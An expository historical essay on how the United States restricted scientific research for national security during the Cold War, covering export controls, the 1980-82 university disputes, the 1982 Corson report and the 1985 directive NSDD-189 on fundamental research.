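# Scientific openness and national security controls in the United States: the Cold War settlements and frontier AI research

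## The government's tools for restricting research, and the dispute of 1980 to 1982

Scientists in the United States ordinarily publish their results, criticise each other's work and train students from many countries. The federal government pays for much of this research, but since the Second World War it has wanted to keep some of it from hostile states, above all the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The conflict intensified between 1980 and 1982, when officials began to restrict universities under rules that Congress and earlier administrations had designed mainly for weapons, blueprints and machinery. The dispute led to a 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, which left unclassified "fundamental research" free of restrictions. The directive's term covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary or industrial work.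 In June 2026 related export controls reached private companies that develop the most capable AI models, and the 1985 settlement, which was not written with such research in mind, became a possible template for it.

### Five tools and two special statutes

The National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), by a panel chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, gives the fullest description of the government's powers at the time. It lists five tools, which the table shows as they stood in 1982. Export controls take two lines because two departments run them.

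| Tool | Who decides | Whom it binds | What happens to someone who disobeys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification | About 7,000 officials with authority under an executive order | Government employees, contractors, licensees and grantees | Stringent penalties under several statutes |
| Export controls: EAR | Commerce Department | Anyone who exports goods or technical data with civil and military uses | For wilful violations, up to 10 years in prison and $250,000 for a person, or at least $1 million at the maximum for a company; civil fines and loss of export privileges for others |
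| Export controls: ITAR | State Department | Anyone who exports arms or data about them | Up to 2 years in prison and $100,000; administrative penalties |
| Conditions in grants and contracts | The agency that pays, by negotiation | The university or firm that takes the money | The agency can cancel the contract |
| Voluntary review | The author, at an agency's request | Nobody, in law | Nothing |
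| Visas and exchange terms | State Department | The foreign visitor | Refusal of entry, or deportation |

Classification formally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know. It is the only one of the five tools that excludes everyone else, including Americans. Officials may classify information only where disclosure could damage national security, and the order that President Reagan issued in 1982 exempted basic research "not clearly related to the national security". The order also covered only information that the government owned, produced or controlled, so it largely did not apply to a professor who had private funding and no access to secrets.

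Two sets of export controls apply to technical data as well as hardware, even when the data are not classified. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover items with both civil and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover arms. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* describes much the same division under later law. The rules could also apply to disclosures inside the United States. Under the ITAR, a scientist who disclosed controlled data to a foreign national in an American laboratory had exported them; the EAR covered a domestic release if the speaker knew the data would go abroad. Lawyers now call the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States a "deemed export", because the law treats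 it as an export to that person's country.

Most academic work fell under a "general license" in the EAR, which required no application. It covered published data, open conferences, university teaching and scientific information without a direct and significant link to industrial processes. The ITAR exempted little of use to scientists beyond data already in print. But universities had rarely dealt with either system. The State Department handled 35,800 license applications in fiscal year 1981, and its officials guessed that at most 5 to 10 a year came from universities.

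The Constitution limits this tool too. American courts are most suspicious of rules that require people to get permission before they speak. In 1978 a federal appeals court, in *United States v. Edler*, read the ITAR as covering only data "significantly and directly related" to specific arms. The National Academy of Sciences thought that using either set of rules to stop a scientist from publishing in a domestic journal might well be unconstitutional.

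A contract avoids much of that difficulty because the researcher has agreed to its terms. In 1982 the Pentagon was considering a form of prepublication review, in which an agency sees a manuscript before it is published and may ask for changes. If the agency did not respond within 30 to 60 days, the author could publish. If it objected, the author would have to change the paper or seek an export licence, even to publish in the United States. A university that disliked the terms could decline the funding.

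The only working example of voluntary review was in cryptography, where authors sent papers to the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking service. Visa controls were legally binding and received almost no scrutiny from judges, but officials seldom used them to protect technology because they had too many applications and knew too little about the applicants.

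Two statutes operate outside this scheme. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons and nuclear power secret automatically, from the moment it exists. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the Commissioner of Patents to issue a secrecy order, which forbids disclosure of an invention and withholds its patent.

### Why Washington grew alarmed

In the 1970s American policy favoured trade and scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. Wallerstein (1982), in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, traces how that changed. In 1976 a Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus less on products and more on the know-how to design and make them. Congress wrote the idea into the Export Administration Act of 1979. This mattered for what followed because know-how,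 unlike a machine, can leave the country through a lecture or in a graduate student's memory. Relations then worsened when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and sent the physicist Andrei Sakharov into internal exile.

Officials believed that the American lead in military technology was shrinking and that Soviet gains depended on Western work. Weapons relied more and more on lasers and microelectronics, fields in which commercial research had ended the government's monopoly on new knowledge. Trade and exchanges had also opened more routes for leakage. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the Soviet intelligence network to a "gigantic vacuum cleaner". *What price security?* (Corson, 1983) reproduced a Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) list of what the Soviets had obtained: computer designs, semiconductor manufacturing equipment, missile guidance subsystems, and precision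 machinery for ball bearings. The list consists largely of equipment and production methods, so how much universities had contributed to the leakage was open to dispute.

### Meetings and visitors

The first cases came in February 1980, when the Commerce Department told the American Vacuum Society that it needed an export licence before it could admit scientists from the Communist bloc to a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage. Physics Today reported in June 1981 that the society had to "disinvite" several people. Also in February 1980, the State Department denied visas to eight Soviet scientists who planned to attend a meeting on laser fusion. That autumn, Commerce warned Cornell University that it needed a licence before an East European visitor could hear anything that was not already public. Cornell judged the condition unworkable and unfair to the visitor, and withdrew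 the invitation.

Officials also wrote to universities about scholars and students already on campus or on their way, in correspondence that the National Academy of Sciences later printed in part. In September 1981 a State Department officer wrote to a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota about Qi Yulu, a visiting Chinese scholar. The letter suggested that Qi see no source code, hardware design data or unpublished government-funded work, and do only "minimal" applied research. The university's president, C. Peter Magrath, replied that unpublished government-funded research was all over the campus. The department had also asked for notice before any visit to a research facility. Magrath took this to mean that the university would have to either confine Qi to the student union or telephone Washington several times a day. The officer answered that Magrath had misunderstood, that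 these were interim suggestions, and that he would redraft his form letter. Magrath still refused to follow the suggestions. University lawyers had found no duty to report a scholar's movements, and the department had not cited one.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a similar exchange over a Soviet chemist, whom the State Department wanted to keep away from nutrition research and genetic engineering. The provost replied that MIT could not accept or enforce such restrictions. Stanford gave much the same answer about Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics expert whom the department wanted to limit to theoretical work. According to Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, the department seemed to relent but then refused him a visa, a decision in which universities had no say.

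### The chip programme

The dispute over Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) concerned research that the Pentagon itself was buying. The programme began in March 1980 and cost about $918 million over ten years. According to the VHSIC Program Office's *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (1990), it was started because the microelectronics in military equipment were ten or more years behind the commercial market, and the gap was growing. On 12 December 1980 the programme's director circulated a memorandum suggesting that the EAR and ITAR might govern unclassified results, and that only US citizens and immigrants should work on the projects. The proposal depended on officials being able to separate basic research from work on chip design, fabrication methods and software, which they would normally refuse permission to publish.

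In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, the California Institute of Technology, MIT, Cornell and the University of California protested in a letter that the National Academy of Sciences reprinted. They wrote that nobody had previously applied these regulations to ordinary university work, and that the rules, read literally, would stop a professor from lecturing on some subjects with foreign students in the room. They argued that no worthwhile engineering course could separate theory from practice as the memorandum supposed, and that universities had neither the structure nor the staff to police conversations. To contain the research, they wrote, the Pentagon would have to classify the whole programme, which they thought self-defeating because "the science underlying high technologies cannot be put back into the bottle".

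A Pentagon task force under William Perry, a former under secretary of defense, then proposed a sliding scale. Basic research would be free of controls, commercially valuable research would fall under the EAR, militarily sensitive dual-use research would fall under the ITAR, and purely military technology would be classified. Leaks came from the Pentagon as well as the universities. In the CIA's *Technology Transfer*, a memorandum from early 1982, a member of the agency's science advisory panel complained that the Pentagon's newsletter had published the VHSIC programme's progress in detail. By 1990 the programme office saw no reason to single out VHSIC devices for special control, because American industry had absorbed the technology and comparable chips were available in Europe and the western Pacific.

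### Inman's warning

On 7 January 1982 Admiral Bobby Inman, deputy director of the CIA and a former head of the NSA, addressed the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He predicted a "tidal wave" of public outrage and restrictive laws if scientists did not agree to voluntary review by intelligence agencies, according to a Washington Post account reposted in *Twelve year flashback to Admiral Bobby Inman* (Gilmore, 1994).

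Inman published a milder version a month later. In *Classifying Science*, Inman (1982) proposed that peer review should consider potential harm to the nation, both before research starts and before publication, with quick appeals and compensation for those whose work was held back. He named computer hardware and software, lasers, crop projections and manufacturing procedures among the fields at risk. He argued that scientists who invoked freedom were being "somewhat disingenuous", because they accepted limits on publication from corporate sponsors who wanted to protect trade secrets. He answered the complaint that the government had never made its case in public by saying that the reasons for secrecy were often more sensitive than the information itself, and that congressional committees could examine them behind closed doors.

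William Carey, the association's executive officer, answered in the same pages, calling the plan open-ended censorship by the CIA, without precedent in peacetime. This description went beyond Inman's text, which gave no agency a veto and left the details for later. But the lack of limits was part of Carey's objection, since the plan could extend to every discipline, in industry as well as universities. He expected reviewers to search for key words because they could not judge the science. He wrote that discoveries come when one scientist's clue collides with another's, and that controls had weakened Soviet science. Scientists, he said, believed in "security by achievement" over "security by concealment". He allowed for exceptions. If cryptography needed the kind of secrecy that covers nuclear weapons, he thought the government should argue for it before Congress.

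After Carey's concession, the two men disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that some research had to stay secret. They differed over who should decide which research that was, and whether an agency could ask for restraint without first defining what it wanted to protect. In March 1982 the Academy and the Pentagon agreed to set up Corson's panel to study the matter.

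### The San Diego papers

The largest incident occurred just after the panel had finished its deliberations, at the annual technical symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers (SPIE), held in San Diego from 23 to 27 August 1982. Physics Today's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology* (1983) describes what happened. The night before the opening, the Commerce Department sent the society a telegram saying that some talks might break export rules. In the morning, Pentagon representatives called speakers one by one to a hotel room and asked whether the Defense Department had paid for the work and whether they had clearance to present it. One industrial engineer recalled that nobody had told him to withdraw, but that he did so because the thought of the penalties scared him.

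Authors withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Early press reports gave figures of about 90 to 100, but the National Academy of Sciences and Physics Today both adopted the higher count.

The Pentagon defended the action. Ackland and Atlas quoted Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, as saying that "a significant security disaster was averted". Four Soviet scientists were attending, and officials held that most of the papers contained ITAR-controlled data. They blamed the late notice on contractors who had sent in their papers only two or three weeks ahead. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts who lost two talks, said that everything in them came from open literature or his own unclassified experiment. Most of the affected papers came from government employees or Pentagon-funded projects, so the department could have reviewed them months earlier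 under its own contracts. By early 1983 Corson expected many of them to appear in the published proceedings, which suggests that the review procedure was more at fault than the authors' judgement. Even Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the episode "unfortunate and ill-timed".

### Chronology, 1940 to 1985

The earlier dates follow Wallerstein; those for 1985 come from *Controls on Sensitive Research* (1986), an article in the MRS Bulletin.

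| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1940 | Federal export controls begin in July. |
| 1946 | Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act. |
| 1949 | The Export Control Act carries wartime licensing into the Cold War. The United States and its allies form COCOM, an informal committee that coordinates their embargoes. |
| 1951 | Congress passes the Invention Secrecy Act. |
| 1954 | The government establishes the ITAR. |
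| 1969 | A new Export Administration Act encourages trade with all nations, Communist ones included. |
| 1976 | Congress passes the Arms Export Control Act. The Bucy report urges controls on know-how. |
| 1979 | A further Export Administration Act turns the controls towards technology. |
| 1980 | Officials restrict foreign attendance at two scientific meetings. The VHSIC programme begins. |
| 1981 | Five university presidents protest against export rules on campus. |
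| 1982 | Inman warns scientists in January. Authors withdraw the San Diego papers in August. The Corson report appears in the autumn. |
| 1985 | Congress amends the export law in July to support free scholarly communication. Reagan signs NSDD-189 on 21 September. |

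## Measuring the leak and sorting research: the Corson report

Before proposing a rule, Corson's panel had to determine how much American research had added to Soviet military strength. It worked from March to September 1982 with access to secret intelligence. The panel concluded that universities had contributed very little to the leak, that nearly all their research should stay open, and that a few projects called for limits short of classification.

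### The panel and its briefings

The panel had 19 members. Twelve came from universities, including the presidents of Columbia, Michigan and Rice. The other seven included executives of Varian Associates and TRW, a lawyer, and a former Comptroller General, the government's chief auditor. Several members knew the problem from the government's side. Samuel Phillips, for example, had directed the NSA, and William Perry had led the Pentagon's task force on the chip programme.

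The Defense Department paid part of the cost, and the National Science Foundation, three scientific societies and the Academy itself paid the rest. The panel heard briefings from Inman, Carey and Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who later defended the withdrawal of the San Diego papers.

All panel members were to hold security clearances so that the intelligence agencies could show them classified evidence. The full panel heard three secret briefings. Six members with the highest clearances then met intelligence officials twice more, on 5 May and 21 June 1982, and wrote a classified memorandum for their colleagues. The public version, *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), covers what harm open scientific communication had done so far, but does not examine what tighter or looser controls would do.

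Outsiders could not check this evidence, and two meetings is not much for so large a subject. But the six members set their own agenda, and the officials who briefed them had good reason to present their strongest examples, because Inman and others in government wanted more control over research.

### How technology reached the Soviet Union

The panel accepted that the leak was large and that part of it had damaged American security. The National Academy of Sciences listed 17 possible channels, from legal purchases, patents and trade shows to bribery and industrial espionage. Intelligence officials attributed about 70 percent of the militarily significant acquisitions to the Soviet and East European intelligence services, which used both open and secret methods. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications. Officials said "a small percentage" came through scientists and students,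 and the six panel members who had seen the most secret material agreed.

The agencies' information about universities consisted almost entirely of episodes in which visitors from the Soviet bloc had abused their status as guests. Some had strayed from their agreed field of study or tried to evade limits on their travel. In one or two cases a visitor had done something clearly illegal. Nobody could connect any of these episodes to a Soviet weapon.

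Deutch and colleagues also doubted some of the suspicions. They found that some intelligence officers took long hours in the library, or a lack of total dedication to the assigned project, as signs of spying. By that standard, they wrote, most American researchers would look suspect on their own campuses. They also criticised some scientists for filing reports on foreign visitors late or not at all, even when a government contract required them.

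The panel worried mainly about know-how, the practical steps that turn a scientific principle into a product. The National Academy of Sciences compared it to a recipe. Published results seldom have direct military uses, but manufacturing know-how may have them immediately. People rarely pass it on in a paper or a short conversation, and a visitor acquires it by working beside a research team for a long time. University laboratories were doing more work that involved know-how, partly because they had sought more industry funding and partly because the equipment for making a device was often an extension of the equipment for studying it. The panel therefore worried much more about a foreign researcher who spent a year in a chip laboratory than about one who attended a lecture there.

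### The CIA's report and the Pentagon's update

The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982) reprints the CIA's account from that April. The CIA saw more danger in exchanges than the panel did. It wrote that Soviet candidates nearly always proposed research in fields with direct military uses where the Soviet Union was behind. One programme for graduate students and young faculty received about 50 proposals a year, and American reviewers found more than a third of them completely unacceptable.

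Deutch and colleagues gave figures that sound much milder. The government's Committee on Exchanges formally reviewed only about 7 percent of the visits it screened and judged about a third of those, or roughly 2 percent of all visits screened, to pose significant problems. The two accounts are consistent because the CIA had chosen a single programme that attracted young scientists in technical fields, while the committee screened visitors of every kind.

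The cases the CIA could document in detail had little to do with universities. William Bell, a radar engineer at a defence company, sold more than 20 highly classified reports to a Polish intelligence officer for $110,000. The Soviet Union legally bought American grinding machines that could make precision bearings for missile guidance. It also bought two floating dry docks for civilian use, then sent them to its navy. The CIA's one striking academic case involved a Soviet scientist who obtained a place in research on fuel-air explosives. The agency inferred that he "almost certainly" went home to work on related weapons.

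The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) provided better evidence. It drew largely on internal Soviet documents, according to The New York Times' *U.S. Says Soviet Copies Some* (1985). The documents came from a KGB officer whom French intelligence called Farewell. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* identifies him as Vladimir Vetrov. The documents described how the Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, gathered requests for Western equipment and papers from 12 ministries, assigned them to collectors and reported every year on the results.

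Between 1976 and 1980 the collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests. In the late 1970s and early 1980s the intelligence services and their East European partners met 60 to 70 percent of the requests the VPK counted as satisfied, and helped make about 90 percent of the acquisitions the Soviets considered most significant. The Soviet Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which the Pentagon grouped together as "overt and academic-related collectors", met about 20 percent of the requests but supplied only about 5 percent of the most significant material.

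The Pentagon's 5 percent figure counts material by who collected it, not where it came from, so it does not measure the universities' share of the damage. American universities may have accounted for much less, because the three bodies also worked through business contacts and in many countries. But the figure also leaves out what KGB officers collected while posing as exchange scholars, and what the KGB and the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, gathered at scientific meetings.

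The meetings supplied the kind of example that nobody had shown Corson's panel. The VPK named at least 35 conferences worldwide as possible sources, and the Soviets rated some of what they obtained there among their most significant acquisitions. Papers from an International Radar Conference, for instance, helped them improve circuits for satellite radars. But they estimated that a group of the most useful conferences had saved them only about 100 man-years of work, whereas documents on the radar of a single American fighter, the F-18, probably saved more than a thousand.

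The number of American academic centres on Soviet target lists rose from about 20 to more than 60 between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Most of what the VPK wanted from them was applied technology and engineering, not basic research. The Pentagon noticed that the backgrounds of Soviet bloc scientists visiting certain universities roughly matched the fields Soviet military researchers had asked about, but it had little evidence that anyone had told particular visitors what to collect.

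Much of the open material that helped Soviet designers came from the U.S. government itself. About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 Western documents that the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified. In aerospace, their most important unclassified sources were NASA papers and studies by NASA contractors, which saved them years of work on their own space shuttle.

The Pentagon's findings also complicate the panel's emphasis on know-how. Most of the VPK's requests for "technology" were for hardware, and the Pentagon concluded that Soviet engineers got more immediate value from equipment, which they could copy or put straight into a production line. The Academy returned to this point in its 1987 report on export controls, *Balancing the National Interest*. One chapter, the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, argued that copying a device usually fails without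 the industrial base and manufacturing skill behind it, so losing a few units of most products would do little military harm. The 1987 panel made an exception for "keystone" equipment, such as the bearing grinders, because a few such machines can produce other hardware in quantity. On this view, the 1982 panel was right to worry about production methods, but they could be transferred abroad through exported machines as well as through visitors.

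The 1987 panel ranked espionage as the most significant channel of loss. It added that export controls do little to stop spies, so the government could not cite Soviet espionage successes as a reason to change controls on civil technology. The same reasoning applies to universities. If most of the serious losses came from stolen military secrets, restrictions on unclassified research would not have prevented them.

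### Gaps in the evidence

To measure the harm done through any one channel, an analyst would have to follow information through four steps, which the National Academy of Sciences described as the attempt to obtain it, its transfer, its absorption into Soviet technology, and the resulting gain in military strength. In 1982 the agencies knew a fair amount about the attempts but very little about the military gains. The interagency committee responsible for the subject had received its assignment only in late 1981.

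The agencies had also not looked very hard at universities, because they gave priority to larger losses elsewhere. Deutch and colleagues compared the search for university losses to that for a "needle in the haystack". The absence of proven cases was therefore weaker evidence than it appears, and the panel admitted that readers could interpret it in different ways.

Deutch and colleagues believed that losses through personal contact had been small partly because the government had screened exchange visitors for many years and had refused or altered some of their programmes. The finding that little had leaked through universities therefore describes a system that already had some controls, and we cannot infer from it what would have happened without them. The public debate mostly overlooked this difficulty.

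The Soviet documents filled some of these gaps, but the National Academies pointed out that the officials who wrote them had a motive to exaggerate their success to their superiors. The 1987 panel found that analysts could rarely say with much confidence that Western civil technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet weapon. The Pentagon had commissioned a separate study to estimate the cost of the losses, but the panel found its method and conclusions unconvincing.

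Corson's panel had no doubt that open publication had strengthened Soviet science. But nobody could measure the contribution of basic research, because any military benefit might take 10 or 20 years to appear and Soviet scientists could have learned much of the same science from other countries. Intelligence officials expected Soviet collectors to turn to universities as the government closed other channels. The panel thought this possible but saw no basis for a useful forecast.

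### Three classes and four criteria

The panel sorted university research into three classes. It wanted no limits on access or communication for the vast majority of research, applied as well as basic. It said the government should consider classifying government-supported research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time, and that each university should decide for itself whether to accept such work. The panel also described a small "gray area" between open and classified research, made up of the few kinds of university research that it thought called for some limits but not classification.

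In the recommendations that the National Academy of Sciences published, officials may restrict university research only if it involves a technology that meets all four of these criteria:

1. The technology is advancing quickly, and basic discoveries soon find applications.
2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civil and military uses and the research concerns methods of production.
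3. The Soviet Union would gain a significant military advantage in the near term by acquiring it.
4. No other country could supply the information, except friendly ones that guard it as securely as the United States does.

Because all of these conditions must hold, an official who wants to restrict research has to make the case for every one of them, or the research stays open.

The panel expected some work on large-scale integrated circuits to meet its criteria, because campus research could merge directly into process technology with possible military uses. It published no worked example, but its findings are detailed enough to construct one. Suppose a university laboratory with a Pentagon contract develops a better way to etch circuits onto silicon. Microelectronics was advancing fast, and new results soon reached factories. Chips had both civil and military uses, and etching is a production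 method. A theoretical study of how electrons move through silicon would probably fail this last test. The CIA had reported that Soviet chip-making depended heavily on Western equipment and that the Soviets were trying to get advanced chip technology from Western universities, so an official could reasonably argue that a better process would soon help them militarily.

Foreign supply is the hardest part of the case. The Pentagon reported in 1985 that the Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of chip-making equipment from the United States, Japan and Europe. America's partners in COCOM enforced their embargoes unevenly, and Sweden and Switzerland were not members. If a Japanese laboratory knew the same etching technique and Japan guarded it less carefully, the panel's rule would leave the work open. An American restriction would burden the university without keeping the technique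 from the Soviets. The answer could also change within a few years. By 1990 comparable chips were available abroad, so much of the research behind the Pentagon's chip programme would have failed this part of the test for restriction.

If the etching research did meet all four criteria, the official would still have to choose between classifying it and taking a milder measure. The choice would depend on whether the work was demonstrably about to produce a military product.

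The panel gave two examples of research that should stay open. Research on monoclonal antibodies, which biologists make in the laboratory to bind to one chosen target, was developing rapidly and could soon find applications, but the panel saw no way for it to produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamic design had obvious military importance, but the field was mature and changed slowly, and new results were unlikely to help the Soviet Union in the near term.

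These are easy cases. In harder ones, an official has to predict a near-term military advantage, which the panel had just said was difficult to demonstrate even after the event. The panel did not define "significant" or "near-term", or appoint anyone to settle disputes over the criteria. It did recommend that the government create a centre of scientific expertise to weigh the costs and benefits of restrictions, according to the list compiled by the National Academy of Sciences, and suggested the White House science office for the task.

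The panel wanted to apply similar reasoning to the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which Congress had ordered as a guide for export control. The list ran to about 700 pages, and part of it was secret, so some people who were supposed to comply with it could not read it. The panel proposed removing mature technologies, civil technologies not involving production processes, harmless components of sensitive devices, and anything that would not soon improve Soviet defences.

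### Terms for the gray area

The panel allowed two kinds of limit on research that met all the criteria but did not warrant classification, and the university would have to accept both in a written agreement.

The agreement could bar nationals of designated countries from taking a direct part in the government-supported project, but not from university buildings or classes. This followed from the panel's conclusion that the danger of losing know-how lay in a visitor's long immersion in a research programme, and hardly at all in a glimpse of the equipment. The government could also ask a university to report any such visitors it learned were seeking to join the work, but not to monitor them, as the State Department's letters to campuses had seemed to require. The panel recognised that some universities would object even to the reporting.

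The agreement could also require authors to send certain manuscripts to the agency's contract officer when they submitted them to a publisher. The agency would then have 60 days to request changes, but it could not order them, and the university would keep the right to publish. This was considerably weaker than the binding review the Pentagon was considering. The agency could still legally classify research it had supported, so an author who refused a change ran some risk. But the agency would have to use the formal procedure and justify secrecy under its rules. The panel expected few such confrontations because, in its experience, researchers and contract managers could nearly always settle their differences by talking.

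The panel's proposal also required the government to record every restriction imposed under these powers and tabulate them regularly, so that senior officials could supervise how agencies applied the criteria and judge the long-term effects. Otherwise, the gray area could grow one contract at a time without anyone noticing.

The panel did not want officials to use the EAR or the ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research. A contract warns researchers before they begin that their results may be sensitive and lets them negotiate, whereas export rules had reached scientists as letters and telegrams after the work was under way. But a contract binds only those who accept government funding. The panel had concentrated on government-supported research because it thought security problems were most likely to arise there, and it offered no comparable procedure for other research.

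### "Security by accomplishment"

These rules rested on a general argument about where American security came from. The National Academy of Sciences wrote that supporters of stricter controls wanted security through secrecy, while the panel preferred "security by accomplishment". Carey had made much the same case against Inman. The panel conceded that openness would give the Soviet Union some useful science. It thought the United States could accept this because American industry and the armed forces would turn new results into technology faster than their rivals could.

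The argument depends on openness speeding up research at home, and the panel gave several reasons to think it does. Critics anywhere in the world can catch an error before others build on it. Scientists compete to publish first, and methods from one field solve problems in another. Restrictions might also drive the best students away from the subjects that mattered most to defence. The panel's main historical example was the transistor. It said the free circulation of information in the early 1950s had greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries. This is a single success chosen with hindsight, but company executives who wrote to the panel had similar views. They accepted secrecy under defence contracts but feared that tighter export controls would obstruct the flow of information within their own firms.

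The panel also doubted that secrecy could last, citing the atomic bomb as an example. Even without the spies who passed on its secrets, the panel argued, every trained physicist could tell from the bomb's use that such a weapon was possible and roughly how it worked. Other governments could then start their own programmes with confidence.

In a passage that the National Academy of Sciences quoted, Lawrence Brady of the Commerce Department included "unrestricted access to knowledge" in the "soft underbelly" that Soviet intelligence exploited. If a rival can collect results cheaply and use them quickly, an open country pays for research that benefits both sides. The panel acknowledged one version of this problem in a footnote. Some analysts argued that the Soviet Union redesigned its weapons more often than the United States did, and so had more opportunities to fit new technology into them.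 The panel had not been able to explore the point, but it had reasons to doubt that Soviet designers absorbed science quickly, because they tended to be conservative and worked in a secretive, compartmentalised system. Here it cited Alexander's *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition* (1982), a study that the Academy had sponsored.

Harold Shapiro, the president of the University of Michigan, agreed with the recommendations in a comment attached to the report, but noted that the panel had taken American defence policy as given, including its general attitude to classification. He did not think this starting point was self-evident.

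Three years later the Pentagon offered evidence that Soviet designers absorbed Western technology better than the panel had supposed. It estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years. This is a serious challenge to a strategy that relies on staying ahead. But the Pentagon attributed the change largely to manufacturing equipment that the Soviets had bought illegally, and closing university laboratories to foreigners would not have stopped those purchases.

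The Academy's 1987 panel was less impressed by Soviet progress. It estimated that the Soviet Union was on average about 5 to 10 years behind the West in most technologies with both civil and military uses and did not appear to be catching up, although many of its weapons in service were as modern as Western ones. The panel suggested that copying might even have kept the Soviets behind by tying them to outdated designs.

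That estimate offers some support for both openness and controls. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the VPK's collectors met, fully or partly, only about a third of its requests in a given year, and inferred that Western security measures were having some effect. The United States had kept most of its science open while restricting the sale of advanced equipment, so its continued lead does not show how much either policy contributed.

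## Writing the rule: the 1985 directive on fundamental research

Corson's panel could only advise the government, and officials and universities argued about the gray area for the next two years. Pentagon officials wanted to keep it but drop some of the panel's safeguards. They drafted rules that would have let them review papers on sensitive but unclassified research before publication. For some of the more applied work on campuses, they could also have required changes, which the panel had not allowed. In 1984 the presidents of Caltech, MIT and Stanford warned that their universities would probably refuse research on those terms.

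Richard DeLauer, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, gave way in a memorandum of 1 October 1984, which made classification the means of restricting fundamental research under Pentagon contracts. Part of the gray area survived in the definitions, however. Pentagon rules of 1987 counted all work funded from the basic research budget as fundamental, along with applied research that a university did on campus. They made an exception for rare cases in which the campus work was very likely to reveal how military systems performed, or manufacturing methods unique and critical to defense, and the contract recorded an agreement on restrictions. The exception was close to what Corson's panel had proposed.

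The White House still had to settle the matter for the other agencies. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, described a two-year effort by the White House science office, with the National Security Council bringing the parties together. He also credited Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense. Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 on 21 September 1985, and the White House released it a few days later.

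### The text, clause by clause

The directive, formally titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), is about a page long. Its background section repeats Corson's finding that universities had contributed little to the leak. It then warns that "a more significant problem may well develop" as universities, government and industry worked more closely together.

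Under the directive's definition, basic or applied work counts as fundamental, and not as proprietary or industrial, if its results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". The test is therefore whether scientists customarily publish work of this kind, which a professor can judge without a security clearance. Officials do not have to assess what the technology could do for an enemy, as Corson's criteria would have required. University research on etching circuits, which might have fallen in the panel's gray area, would probably count as fundamental if the university meant to publish it.

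The definition is weak because it rests on custom. If a sponsor persuades a university to accept limits on publication, the results are no longer ordinarily published, and the research may stop being fundamental because of the kind of restriction that the directive rules out.

The policy section opens with the general aim of keeping the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". It then sets a firmer rule that where national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research, the mechanism is classification. On its face, this abolishes the gray area for the whole government. An official who is uneasy about a project can no longer ask for 60 days to review the manuscript, or for certain nationalities to be excluded. The official must either classify the work, with the justification and clearances that involves, or leave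 it alone. Branscomb expected many campuses to turn down classified projects, so an official who chooses secrecy may also lose the researchers.

The directive specifies how officials may restrict research but not when they should. It omits the Corson panel's four criteria and its advice on which projects to classify. Agencies instead apply the general standards of the executive order on classification. The directive also omits the panel's proposals for a record of restrictions and a centre of scientific expertise, so nobody has to count how often agencies restrict research or check whether they do it well.

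The directive is stricter about timing, requiring each agency to decide whether classification is appropriate before it awards a grant or contract. At San Diego, officials had raised their objections the night before the meeting. Under the directive, a university that does not accept secret work can decline an award before it has hired anyone. The protection is incomplete because agencies must also periodically review existing awards "for potential classification", so a project that starts open may later be classified.

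The last sentence forbids any other restriction on "the conduct or reporting" of unclassified fundamental research done with federal money. Reporting covers papers and talks, and conduct presumably includes who may work in the laboratory and with whom. That would rule out the limits on foreign participants that Corson's panel was ready to allow. But the sentence still permits restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

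### The exception for statutes

Branscomb thought this was a subtle "out" that would need watching, because the laws behind the ITAR and the EAR gave agencies express authority over unclassified information. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was harsher, describing the administration as "once again shaking the reins of control". The cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive stressed that agencies kept their statutory powers over unclassified information, but did not mention any need to preserve open communication or to use those powers with caution.

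The directive had to make some exception for statutes, because a president cannot suspend an act of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act, for example, would have kept nuclear information secret whatever Reagan signed. But the exception is troublingly broad. The export laws leave the details to regulations that the departments write themselves, so a restriction Congress never voted on may still count as one "provided in" a statute. The Commerce Department was redrafting its own research exemption at the time, and Branscomb expected the argument to shift to that exemption.

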